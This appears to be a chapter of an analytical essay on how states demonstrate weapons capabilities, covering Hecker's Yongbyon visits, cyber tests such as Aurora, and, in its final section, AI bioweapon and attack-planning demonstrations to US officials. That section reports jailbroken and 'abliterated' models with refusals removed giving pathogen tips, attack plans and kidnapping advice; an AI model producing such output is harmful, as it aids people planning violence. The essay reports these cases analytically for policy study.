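F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered the nuclear weapons program ended because the Cold War threat was fading. Technicians took apart six finished devices, and South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk did not tell Parliament about the bombs until March 24, 1993, so South Africa had disarmed before it showed any of the program to anyone.

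The treaty did not oblige South Africa to report past weapons work. According to the Belfer Center, South Africa's 1991 inventory of nuclear material for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not mention any. Inspectors soon became suspicious because it listed a large stock of weapons-grade uranium metal. They also knew from Western intelligence about a building where scientists had once tested the uranium for a device, and South Africa let them in when they asked.

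After de Klerk's announcement, the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to the inspection team, according to three agency officials (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995). South Africa said it had destroyed the drawings and computer software, according to *South Africa: New IAEA Role Developing*, an account from the time of the inspections. The inspectors could still compare the enrichment plant's operating records with the uranium on hand.

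The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the plant had produced about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched above 80 percent. One device needed about 55 kilograms, so if 14 percent of the uranium had been unaccounted for, the missing material would have been enough for another bomb. In August 1994 the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that South Africa had dismantled the arsenal, according to South African History Online's *The Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons* (2011).

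### The invitation to Yongbyon

North Korea went further than South Africa by displaying its nuclear program. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, it had frozen plutonium production at Yongbyon, a complex about 100 kilometers north of Pyongyang. IAEA inspectors monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods there. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two modern power reactors.

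In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. The United States and its partners suspended the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and restarted its reactor. It then said it had extracted the plutonium from the fuel rods to strengthen its "deterrent".

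In January 2004 the North Koreans invited John Lewis, a Stanford scholar who had been holding discussions with them since 1987. He brought Siegfried Hecker, who as director of Los Alamos had been in the control room for the 1988 Nevada explosion. A former American envoy, Jack Pritchard, and two Senate staff members came too. Like the physicists on the *Slava*, they were unofficial visitors and could not negotiate.

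In his written testimony to the Senate, *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, Hecker (2004) suggested that the hosts wanted independent confirmation because they suspected Washington did not believe them. They were also trying to persuade Washington to accept a freeze. Vice Foreign Minister Kim Gye Gwan offered to stop making, testing and transferring nuclear weapons. According to Hecker's slides for a talk a month later, *Visit to Yongbyon Nuclear Facilities in North Korea* (2004), Kim wanted a security assurance, an end to sanctions, energy supplies and removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism in exchange. He told the visitors that the tour would show them how important a freeze was, and that the arsenal could grow if Washington waited.

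Kim also worried that the United States might use Hecker's findings as a pretext to attack. He needed a display alarming enough to raise the value of a freeze but not so alarming that it started a war.

The hosts controlled access to the site but did not ask for secrecy. Two days after the tour, North Korea's Foreign Ministry announced that it had shown the delegation its "nuclear deterrent" (Kerr 2004, *U.S. Delegation Visits North Korea*). Hecker briefed senators behind closed doors on January 20 and testified in public the next day.

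### The reactor and the empty pool

The visitors spent less than seven hours at Yongbyon on January 8. The control room displays indicated that the small reactor was running, and steam from its cooling tower confirmed it. Hecker estimated that it was producing about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, though he could not tell how well it had run in 2003.

They also drove past a larger reactor that workers had left unfinished in 1994. It could have produced about 56 kilograms of plutonium a year, but its concrete had cracked and its steel had corroded. This was probably the most reassuring thing the visitors saw, because it meant North Korea could not speed up production soon.

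At the storage pool, many of the 400 steel canisters that had held the fuel rods were missing or open. The hosts said this proved that the rods were gone. When Hecker pointed out that some canisters were still closed, they let him choose one at random and opened it underwater, and it was empty.

Letting Hecker choose the canister made the test hard to stage, but one canister is a small sample. If a tenth of the closed canisters had still contained rods, he would have had a 90 percent chance of picking an empty one. The missing and open canisters were better evidence that most of the rods had left the pool. The hosts might have moved the rods elsewhere, but Hecker thought this would have been dangerous and made little sense. He asked to see another storage building, but the hosts refused, saying nobody was working there.

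At the reprocessing plant, where chemists separate plutonium from used fuel, engineers said they had processed all 50 tonnes of fuel between mid-January and the end of June 2003. At their claimed capacity of 375 kilograms a day, the work would have taken 133 days, so their account was at least consistent. They answered Hecker's technical questions well. But the plant was idle, and he could not tell whether it had run six months earlier. He also could not see the sealed boxes in which workers would have turned the plutonium into metal.

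### The jar

When Hecker said he was still not convinced, the hosts offered to show him the product. They brought a red metal case into a conference room. The case contained a wooden box with two glass jars. One held a green powder, which they said was 150 grams of a plutonium compound. The other held what they said was 200 grams of plutonium metal, a thin-walled funnel left over from a casting.

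Hecker had brought no instruments, but he had handled a lot of plutonium in his career. According to his testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing *An Update on North Korean Nuclear Developments* (2004), he put on gloves and picked up the jar with the metal. Plutonium is about one and a half times as dense as lead and gives off heat as it decays. The jar felt reasonably heavy, and it was slightly warm in an unheated building. He then asked the hosts to check his gloves for contamination, and the radiation detector went off as soon as a technician switched it on near the box.

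None of this identified the metal. Hecker's rough measurements give the funnel a volume of about 14 cubic centimeters, so a weight of 200 grams would mean a density of about 14 grams per cubic centimeter. This is close to the 15 to 16 that the hosts claimed, but the hosts also supplied the weight. A lead funnel of the same size would weigh about 160 grams, and the difference is hard to feel through a thick glass jar. Lead would not have been warm or radioactive, but the hosts could have added something that was.

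The hosts also needed to show that the plutonium was new, because North Korea might have made some before the 1994 freeze. The center's director correctly told Hecker which measurement would settle this. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years, and reprocessing removes the americium that has built up. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is therefore approximately

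2^(*t* / 14.3) − 1.

Metal from the 2003 campaign would have had a ratio of 0.02 to 0.05, compared with about 0.95 for plutonium from the plant's trial run in spring 1990. A laboratory could easily have told them apart, but Hecker had no way to measure the ratio at Yongbyon.

### Three claims about a deterrent

The North Korean officials kept telling Hecker that he had now seen their deterrent. He replied that he had not, because a country with a deterrent must at least be able to make plutonium metal, build a nuclear device from it and fit the device to a delivery system.

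He accepted the first with reservations. The plant, the staff and the sample suggested that North Korea could make plutonium metal. He had seen no evidence for the other two. The officials proposed that he judge the rest from the competence of the people at Yongbyon, but he answered that they had shown him good reactor physics and chemical engineering. Building a bomb also takes advanced computation, high explosives and more metallurgy. He asked to meet someone who worked on these subjects, and that evening the officials told him there was not enough time.

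North Korea may have had a bomb despite Hecker's caution. Kerr reports that the CIA told Congress in August 2003 that North Korea had one or two simple weapons. In his February talk, Hecker himself said that governments had to assume North Korea could build at least a primitive device once it had the metal. A government can reasonably plan for a weapon that a witness has not seen, but Hecker's caution kept North Korea from citing him as proof that it had one.

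To the visitors' disappointment, Kim said that North Korea had no uranium enrichment program, equipment or experts. Lewis tried to make an admission easier by suggesting that it might have some equipment without a full program, but Kim denied that too. Hecker could not check the denial. The CIA had concluded in 2002 that North Korea had begun developing centrifuges about two years earlier and was building a plant, according to 38 North's *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea* (2018).

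### From talks to a test and a shutdown

North Korea was already negotiating with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea in the six-party talks. The first round, in August 2003, had achieved little. In September 2005 the six governments agreed in principle on a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons, but in October 2006 North Korea carried out its first nuclear test.

Hecker later wrote that North Korea had used plutonium from the rods in its bomb. The test was much better evidence than the jar had been that North Korea could build a nuclear device, though it did not show that a missile could carry one.

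The talks continued after the test, and on February 13, 2007, the six governments agreed on how to carry out the 2005 statement, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Hinge Points*. North Korea shut down the reactor that July and began disabling parts of Yongbyon. In February 2008 Hecker inspected the disablement work at a building that had made fuel rods. That June North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower.

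The shutdown lasted for years, but the agreement collapsed in 2009. After the United Nations condemned a North Korean rocket launch that April, North Korea left the talks, expelled the inspectors and soon tested a second bomb. It also reprocessed the remaining used fuel and, as officials later told Hecker, gave the plutonium to the military.

### The centrifuge hall

On November 12, 2010, Hecker returned to Yongbyon with Lewis and Robert Carlin, also of Stanford. He told Physics Today in Guinnessy's *Visiting North Korea* that their contacts over the previous seven years had made the visit possible. The hosts first showed them the foundations of a small power reactor, then took them to the fuel-rod building that Hecker had inspected in 2008. It had a new blue roof and a completely different interior.

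The visitors looked down through the windows of an observation deck on two halls of centrifuges. These fast-spinning machines separate uranium-235, which fuels bombs and most reactors, from the more common uranium-238. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) described more than a thousand centrifuges, each about 20 centimeters wide and 1.8 meters high. Hecker had expected a few small groups.

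The chief engineer said there were 2,000 centrifuges. The visitors could not count them all, but the layout makes the figure plausible. Each hall had three double rows of machines and, according to the hosts, was about 50 meters long. Fitting 1,000 machines in each hall would require about 167 pairs per double row, or one pair every 30 centimeters. That would leave 10 centimeters between machines, which is consistent with Hecker's description of them as closely spaced.

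Hecker had to take much more on trust. The engineer said the plant was running, but the hosts hurried the visitors past the control room monitors before they could make sense of the numbers. The hosts allowed photographs only outside the guest house, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Hinge Points*. They also claimed to have made every component themselves and to have built the plant in about nineteen months. Hecker did not believe the construction time and thought it more likely that they had first run the machines somewhere else.

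Satellite images support him. North Korea announced in September 2009 that its enrichment experiments had succeeded, but *North Korea from 30,000 feet*, an analysis of the images, concludes that the building could not have been ready by then.

The figure that mattered most was the plant's capacity, which the engineer put at 8,000 separative work units a year. This is the standard measure of the effort needed to separate uranium. The effort per kilogram of product is

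*V*(*p*) + (*F* − 1)*V*(*w*) − *F* *V*(*n*),

where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x* / (1 − *x*)] and *F* = (*p* − *w*) / (*n* − *w*). Here *p*, *n* and *w* are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, in natural uranium and in the waste, and *F* is the number of kilograms of natural uranium needed for each kilogram of product. Natural uranium contains 0.71 percent uranium-235, and the engineer said the waste contained 0.27 percent.

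Reactor fuel enriched to 3.5 percent takes about 4.6 units of separative work per kilogram, while bomb material enriched to 90 percent takes about 200. The plant could make roughly 1.7 tonnes of reactor fuel a year or, if engineers reconnected the centrifuges, about 40 kilograms of bomb material. Hecker estimated up to 2 tonnes or up to 40 kilograms. South Africa's simple bombs needed 55 kilograms each, but more advanced designs need much less.

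If the stated capacity was right, each machine did four times as much work as the ones Iran was running, which fits Hecker's judgment that North Korea's were a more advanced type. He thought the plant was meant to make reactor fuel, because it would make little sense to put a bomb factory at a site inspectors knew and then show it to foreigners. But in *What I Found in North Korea* (2010), he also wrote that North Korea was highly likely to have a hidden plant for bomb material.

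The display showed that the enrichment program was much bigger than Hecker and most other analysts had believed. Kim's denial in 2004 was almost certainly false. The display also made analysts less confident of finding other plants, since North Korea had built this one unnoticed in the middle of its best-known nuclear site. Hecker still estimated that North Korea had enough plutonium for four to eight simple bombs.

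### The deal of February 2012

Hecker and Carlin briefed Secretary of State Hillary Clinton on November 23, 2010. The United States and North Korea held talks in Geneva in October 2011 (Lewis, Hayes and Bruce, *Kim Jong Il's Nuclear Diplomacy and the US Opening*, 2011). On February 29, 2012, they announced a deal. North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, and readmit inspectors there. The United States would provide 240,000 tonnes of food.

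Two weeks later North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite. Washington considered this a breach, because the rocket used the same technology as a long-range missile. North Korea launched it anyway in April. The rocket failed, the United States withdrew the food aid, and North Korea tested a third bomb in February 2013.

### Restraint, time and price

The 2004 display had little measurable effect on restraint. Secretary of State Colin Powell had welcomed the freeze offer before the visitors reached Yongbyon, and the reactor ran for another three and a half years after they left. At the rate Hecker gave, it would have produced about 20 kilograms of plutonium in that time. North Korea shut the reactor down in 2007, nine months after its nuclear test, so the test is more likely than the display to have influenced the decision. Hecker hoped that clearer facts would prevent a miscalculation,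 and perhaps they did, but there is no sign that Washington was about to make one.

There is also little evidence that the displays gave North Korea more time. Its program was already advancing while the talks stalled, and Kim had urged Washington to hurry during the 2004 visit.

The 2010 display probably did mean that the United States would have to concede more in a deal. Hecker thought closing the plutonium program had been achievable, but that North Korea would now insist on keeping its centrifuges. It could say it needed them to fuel the new reactor, a more believable civilian purpose than it had ever had for its plutonium. But the United States could not have bargained over the plant without knowing about it, and in 2012 it obtained a promise to stop enrichment at Yongbyon. The promise did not cover any hidden plant elsewhere.

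North Korea lost credibility in gaining this leverage, because showing the centrifuges revealed that its years of denials had been false. Hecker and Carlin wrote in *North Korea in 2011* that the discovery had left Washington and Seoul reluctant to negotiate. Both men favored talks and had no reason to exaggerate that reluctance.

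## Cyber weapons and the cost of showing them

A government that shows a cyber weapon may lose it, whereas North Korea still had its centrifuges after American visitors saw them in 2010. Cyber weapons usually depend on a flaw in the target's software, and a witness who learns of the flaw can repair it. Two well-known demonstrations of cyber attack, in 1997 and 2007, avoided part of this problem because the United States staged them for its own officials and companies.

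### Eligible Receiver

In June 1997 a team from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, attacked the Defense Department's computer networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. The team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, according to *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018). In the scenario, the hackers first hit the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities to make Washington lift sanctions. They then attacked military networks at Pacific Command and the Pentagon. Role-players also hijacked a ship at sea.

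The declassified papers describe the attacks on power systems as fictional, but the team actually broke into military networks and got far enough to seriously degrade command and control. It used ordinary equipment and tools freely available on the internet. Keith Abernethy, who chose the targets, said the defenders were on the run by the third day, although his team had used only about 30 percent of what it could have.

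The witnesses were officials from several government agencies who were defending against the attack. They could hardly dismiss the result as staged, because the intruders were in their own systems. The public learned very little, and Michael Sare, who led the attacking team, was still campaigning for full declassification more than twenty years later.

Months after the exercise, real intruders broke into military computers in the incident called Solar Sunrise. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing, the intrusions confirmed the exercise's findings, including the lack of an effective warning system. In December 1998 the Defense Department created a joint task force to defend its networks, which after several reorganizations became part of Cyber Command. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* called for policy work and a technical review as next steps, and also proposed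 "selective use" of computer network attack in commanders' exercises. The demonstration therefore encouraged practice in attacking as well as better defense.

### The Aurora test

In early March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton generator by sending commands to the equipment meant to protect it. The test, called Aurora, lasted three minutes and took almost a year to plan, according to Waltman's *Aurora*. The Department of Homeland Security ran the project at an estimated cost of $2.8 million, a figure Dale Peterson (2014) found in the department's files.

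Joe Weiss, an engineer who later worked on a program to fix the weakness, writes in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) that the test was meant to persuade industry executives to take the danger seriously by breaking a machine. The many hacking demonstrations that government laboratories staged from 2004 to 2006 had not persuaded them. No utility executives came to Idaho, but many government officials did, along with three people from industry who were taking part in the test. The department briefed companies privately in Atlanta the following week.

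Senior officials saw a video, and Vice President Dick Cheney was among them, according to an unnamed official in CBS News' *Video Shows Hacker Attack On Power Grid*. Amit Yoran, a former government cybersecurity chief, thought the sight of something catching fire had more effect than talk of "bits and bytes". But a manager at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the grid, objected that the video did not realistically show how the power system would behave. Viewers could not tell from the video whether this objection was right. The three industry participants were better placed to judge, and one of them thought any competent specialist with access to the equipment could have done the same.

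The department marked the findings "For Official Use Only" instead of classifying them. Tim Roxey, who led the private sector's repair effort, explained why in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *To Secure the Electric Grid* (2009), the record of an October 2007 hearing. Private companies owned 85 to 90 percent of the country's critical infrastructure and could not quickly fix a weakness they were not allowed to know about. This limited secrecy lasted about six months, until the Associated Press obtained the video. In 2014 the department released 840 pages of Aurora files to someone who had asked about an unrelated series of foreign attacks with the same name.

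### How slowly the utilities acted

Roxey told the committee that the nuclear power companies finished their repairs on September 20, 2007, three months after starting. He gave much of the credit to voluntary cooperation. But he also described an unusually compact industry, with 104 reactors at 65 sites and a strong regulator.

The rest of the electricity industry was much slower. NERC sent utilities a list of immediate and longer-term measures in June 2007, according to *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell, Chairman*. At the October hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, James Langevin, said he had reason to believe that the industry had not fully carried out the government's recommended repairs. The federal energy regulator was introducing mandatory security standards but told Congress that they still needed improving (FERC 2008). In October 2010, NERC was still asking companies to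 report every six months until they had finished (NERC 2010). A 2013 article in Power Magazine claimed that "virtually no utilities" had acted. Members of the team promoting a hardware fix wrote the article and had an interest in making that claim, but Weiss also counted only two utilities that joined the program.

Peterson, who writes about the security of industrial control systems, considers Aurora a lost opportunity. He thinks officials concentrated on fixing one weakness when they should have used the test to show that many industrial systems were insecure by design. He wonders whether the subject was too close to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges and that many people attribute to the United States. He has no evidence for this, though a government preparing such an attack would have had a motive to keep attention away from the subject.

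No foreign rival watched either demonstration, and neither was meant to produce a limit on attack, so they cannot show whether a rival would accept such a limit. But Aurora is evidence about how fast a cyber weapon loses its value after it is disclosed. The host told the owners of vulnerable equipment what was wrong and how to fix it, yet some of that equipment apparently remained vulnerable for at least six years.

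### Why cyber weapons resist demonstration

Martin Libicki, a specialist in cyber conflict, argued in 2013 that brandishing a particular cyber capability makes it harder to use, because the target will search more closely for the flaw it exploits or find a way around it. He added that cyber weapons have no equivalent of the May Day parade or the mushroom cloud over Bikini. Healey (2023), in *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing*, quotes the first argument to dispute it.

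Libicki's later article, *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* (2018), adds a difficulty that would remain even if nobody repaired anything. A cyber weapon that works against one network may fail against another, whereas a missile that can hit one city can hit any other within range. Even the weapon's owner cannot be sure it will work until its hackers have got into the target. Neither side knows how much harm an attack would do, because the harm is roughly proportional to the time the victim needs to restore its systems, which is also unknown. Leaders who want to take a risk can therefore tell themselves that a threatened attack will fail or do little harm.

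If a host demonstrates a cyber weapon by wrecking its own generator, as in Idaho, the foreign witness can reply that generators in the witness's country are different. A demonstration inside the witness's own network would be far more convincing, as it was in Eligible Receiver. But the host would have to break in first, and the witness's government may treat the intrusion as an attack rather than an invitation to talk.

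Revealing a weapon by using it has drawbacks too. Libicki says Stuxnet and the documents leaked by Edward Snowden made the American arsenal look impressive, but he also thinks Iran almost certainly responded to Stuxnet by flooding American banks with internet traffic. The United States never took credit for Stuxnet, which made it less useful as a deliberate warning.

### How long a known flaw lasts

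Hall and Rowe (2018), in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, distinguish single-use cyber weapons from perishable ones, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. A single-use weapon stops working after its first use because the victim repairs the flaw it exploits. A perishable weapon gradually becomes useless even if its owner never uses it, since someone else may find the flaw or an ordinary software update may remove it. The owner of a perishable weapon loses less by revealing it, because it would eventually have stopped working anyway.

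Hall and Rowe cite a study of 200 ways of exploiting flaws that their makers did not know about. A quarter would last no more than a year and a half before becoming known, but the average was 6.9 years, and AI systems that find software flaws may shorten such lives. If a flaw would stay secret for *T* years and remain usable for another *r* years after discovery, a host that reveals it at the start keeps only

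*r* / (*T* + *r*)

of its useful life. With *T* at 6.9 years, a witness who repairs everything in two weeks leaves the host with about half of one percent. A witness who takes two years leaves it with about 22 percent. The cost of showing the weapon thus depends heavily on who is watching.

Healey, a former White House cyber official, believes most witnesses are slow to fix flaws. He cites research on 5.2 million attempted attacks, of which 66 percent used flaws at least five years old and 37 percent used flaws at least ten years old. Programmers needed two weeks to develop fixes for Log4Shell, a serious flaw found in widely used software in 2021. Nearly a year later, about a quarter or more of downloads of that software were still vulnerable versions. Other research he cites found that defenders gain the advantage within one or two weeks of a fix becoming available, but lose it after six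 or seven months because some organizations never install the fix.

These figures show that old flaws remain useful against some targets, but not that a flaw remains useful against a government that has just seen it demonstrated. Most of the slow organizations in such studies had received no direct warning, and the first figure includes failed attempts. A rival planning its defense would start with the systems it most wanted to protect. If the host explained its weapon, the rival could also start sooner than a victim, which normally has to notice an attack and work out how it happened before it can repair anything. Hall and Rowe cite an average of up to 312 days before anyone discovers an attack through a previously unknown flaw.

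Healey accepts that a weapon aimed at one department or company is the most likely to lose its value quickly, but he points out that this can still take weeks. Russian spies who had entered American government networks through the software company SolarWinds were discovered in late 2020, and the government needed more than three months to remove them completely. A threat might therefore last long enough to matter in a military crisis.

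Arms control differs because an agreement has to last for years. A host that showed a rival a flaw in the rival's air defenses could expect the rival to repair it well before negotiations ended. The host might still use the flaw against hospitals and small companies that had not installed the repair, but a limit on cyber attacks would be most likely to protect those targets.

### Revealing one flaw as a sample

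In *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, Neuman and Poznansky (2016) argue that a government can gain from giving up a cyber weapon. They imagine a government that privately tells a rival about one unknown flaw in the rival's systems while making a demand. The rival can repair that flaw but has reason to think the government knows of others at least as damaging. Giving up a costly weapon shows that the government is serious, and the choice of weapon indicates how much it cares about the demand. Because the exchange is private, the rival can give in without public embarrassment.

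This solves the problem of proof for the revealed flaw, because the rival's own engineers can test it. It is less certain evidence that the government holds others. Green and Long's finding that states more readily reveal what they can replace supports the idea that more weapons remain. But a government with only two flaws might also reveal one if it expected the rival to believe it had many more. The rival would have to judge how likely that was, because testing the revealed flaw could not show whether the government was bluffing.

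A rival planning its defense would also search the rest of its systems for similar weaknesses. Neuman and Poznansky admit that several weapons may rely on the same weakness to get in, so revealing one could make others useless. They hope weapons built for a particular target will be less exposed to this risk. If so, the weapon shown is also weaker evidence about the rest of the arsenal, because specialized weapons may have little in common.

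A rival that fully believes the message might make the concession, but it might instead spend more on defense or build its own stock of weapons, as governments did after other capability displays. Neuman and Poznansky themselves expect cyber threats to win only lesser concessions. They doubt that Taiwan would surrender its sovereignty to avoid a train derailment.

### Showing a weapon in order to give it up

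Libicki, Healey, and Neuman and Poznansky are mostly concerned with deterrence and coercion, in which one government tries to frighten another while staying armed. For that purpose, it is a loss when the other side repairs the flaw. A government seeking mutual restraint could regard the same repair as the goal. Once both sides have fixed a flaw in their systems, neither can use it against the other, and they don't need inspectors to confirm that a weapon has been destroyed.

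Neuman and Poznansky come close to this when they suggest that a government could reveal a flaw without a threat, as a sign of good faith. The host may also benefit directly, since its own systems may have the same flaw. American utilities used the type of equipment that failed in the Aurora test, and governments often run the same commercial software as their rivals. Someone else may also find the flaw. Hall and Rowe mention Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protects internet traffic. Two companies discovered it within days of each other.

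Exchanging flaws would still not create a verified limit. A government that handed over ten could have a hundred left, and it would choose the ten it valued least. The witnesses at Shikhany faced the same problem when their hosts showed them old chemical shells and said there was nothing else. Inspectors could not solve it by searching military computers, because they would learn how to attack those computers. Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in their dead zone for similar reasons and suggested that states regulate behavior instead of possession.

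International norms on cyber attacks regulate behavior. According to Libicki, the United States has accepted a norm, drafted by a United Nations group of government experts, against attacking critical infrastructure in peacetime. The norm is voluntary and involves no inspections, so it depends on governments keeping their word and on what others can discover about an attack afterwards. Libicki adds that a government that takes the norm lightly may assume that Washington does too, or that Washington will act covertly and deny responsibility. The norm has not prevented attacks on power supplies, and Libicki lists Ukraine's among Russia's targets. One possible demonstration Healey describes, briefly turning off the lights in a rival's city, would probably break the norm.

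President Biden once tried to restrain Russian attacks on American infrastructure by warning President Putin that the United States had a "significant" cyber capability. He said Putin did not know exactly what it was. Biden made this threat without demonstrating the capability, and he asked for restraint only from Russia.

Healey's other examples are also threats or attacks, and Neuman and Poznansky's private disclosure is hypothetical. Neither work describes a government showing a rival a cyber weapon in order to limit such weapons. If it has happened, both governments had good reason to keep it secret. The host would not want to reveal how it had found the flaw that the weapon exploited, and the witness would not want others to know which of its systems had been vulnerable.

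## Dangerous AI capabilities shown to officials, 2023 to 2026

Like the Aurora test, the best-known demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities had a domestic audience. In April 2023 the biochemist Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into an office building next to the West Wing of the White House. He had followed a recipe from an AI chatbot, and the tubes held ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

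### The box at the White House

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had left Casagrande free to brief the government on his findings. A longer extract from Bloomberg's article, quoted in the blogger Chemjobber's *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024), describes where the contents of the box came from. Claude suggested pathogens and gave tips on buying the materials, and Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then bought the synthetic DNA for one of them. A New York Times article, also published in The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), gives a different account, in which Esvelt put the question to OpenAI's ChatGPT and packed the box himself. Both men may have consulted chatbots, but outsiders cannot tell which system the box was supposed to demonstrate.

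The box proved that Esvelt could buy the DNA. This mattered because a company that screens its orders is one of the few parties able to stop an attacker. But Esvelt was an established scientist at a famous university, so a company that filled his order might have refused a stranger's.

The box was much weaker evidence of what the chatbot could do. The officials could not see what was in the tubes or judge whether the recipe would work. The DNA was not infectious without skilled laboratory work, which nobody did in front of them. They would have seen the same box even if the chatbot had been useless to anyone who did not already know how to make a virus.

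Chemjobber thought Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak, and that university libraries were probably a better source for anyone who wanted such weapons. The steak comparison is unfair because Esvelt had bought DNA for a particular pathogen. The remark about libraries raises the better question of how much a chatbot adds to what a determined person could find anyway.

Researchers can test this by giving some novices an AI model and comparing them with novices without one. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial of this kind, which found no significant benefit for novices in a laboratory. The models dated from mid-2025, about two years newer than anything Casagrande could have used. The trial does not rule out a small benefit, or a larger one from later models. The Star similarly reports that, in research on novices, chatbots helped them learn some laboratory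 skills but were not much use for the whole range of tasks needed to make a virus.

ChatGPT did far better on a written test of difficult questions about laboratory methods, outperforming 94 percent of expert virologists. The gap between the two results suggests that a lack of instructions was not the main obstacle for beginners. Trained biologists may gain more. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, told the Times that experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it, and that a chatbot's advice on logistics could help them.

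### The executive order of 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, six months after the briefing. In the text published by the White House, he called for standardized evaluations of AI systems and for ways to reduce their risks before they are used. He also ordered a study of the risks of AI models trained on biological data, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Another provision used federal funding to encourage screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

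The evidence that the box influenced Biden's order is circumstantial. The order dealt with both of Casagrande's subjects, AI and DNA for sale. Bloomberg's blurb for its podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* said that the "stunt" had alarmed White House officials and alerted them to the danger. But Bloomberg was promoting its own story, and officials were hearing the same warning from others. Semafor mentions OpenAI, the RAND Corporation and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told Congress in July 2023 that people could soon misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction. The box probably made the danger more vivid, but these warnings might have led to the same provisions without it.

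President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a later Trump order renewed the funding rule on DNA screening. The box had proved only that someone could buy the materials, and the rule addressed that problem.

Other effects may not have lasted, because the officials convinced by a private demonstration can leave government. The Star reports that several leading biosecurity experts left the executive branch in 2025 and that nobody had replaced them. The White House also removed all the staff of its pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026, according to a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

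### Members of Congress at the keyboard

By the end of 2025, private demonstrations of AI had become a lobbying method. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* reports that the nonprofit CivAI gave about two dozen to lawmakers' offices, security officials and congressional committees in Washington. According to Pluribus News, CivAI also presented to state lawmakers and staff of the federal standards institute. CivAI had built an app that got two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to produce what looked like instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax.

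TIME's reporter could not tell whether the instructions would work. CivAI said that outside experts had found them "by and large correct", while Anthropic's trials had placed that version of Claude below the company's threshold for danger. Both can be true, since a novice may fail even with correct instructions. The demonstration still gave one group of congressional staff a counterexample that disproved what an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier, that safeguards prevented such behavior.

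At a closed session on April 22, 2026, members of the House of Representatives tried AI models without safeguards. They talked to reporters afterwards. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reproduces Dana Nickel's Politico article about the session. The hosts came from NCITE, a counterterrorism research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security funds.

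Ordinary versions of Claude and ChatGPT refuse many harmful requests. In an "abliterated" model, someone has switched off its refusal mechanism. No such models existed in 2023, but NCITE (2026) counts more than 5,000. Anyone can download one for free and run it on a personal computer, where the police cannot trace the questions.

NCITE had asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on the celebration of America's 250th anniversary in Washington. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. According to NCITE (2026), members and students typed in further questions at the session. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress. He got an answer in under three seconds, including the best places to do it.

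Because the members chose their own questions, the hosts could hardly have prepared the answers, much as the North Koreans could not have known which canister Hecker would pick. The session therefore proved that such models exist and do not refuse, but not that their answers were any good. Gabe Evans, a congressman from Colorado, said the models had answered when asked how to make a nuclear bomb, but a congressman cannot tell a working design from a plausible one. The hosts concealed the models' names, which made it harder for members to have other experts repeat the test. It would also have been more informative to compare the models with an ordinary internet search than with a model that refuses.

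The members came out alarmed. August Pfluger of Texas called for guardrails, and Andy Ogles of Tennessee said Congress was "light years behind", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). NCITE returned on September 1 with seven laptop stations for an event aimed at all of Congress. One staffer asked a model whether to carry out the attack it had just planned, and it answered yes. Pedro Allende, an under secretary of homeland security, called typing in a plan oneself "irreplaceable" for a member of Congress.

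Despite the alarm, there was no obvious remedy, because a company's safeguards make no difference once someone has removed them. The main federal measures that summer dealt instead with the newest commercial models, and focused more on hacking than on bombs.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at hacking for general release. The company claimed that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organizations, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Such repairs are a drawback for a government that demonstrates a cyber weapon, but they were the purpose of Project Glasswing. At least one group nevertheless got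 into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

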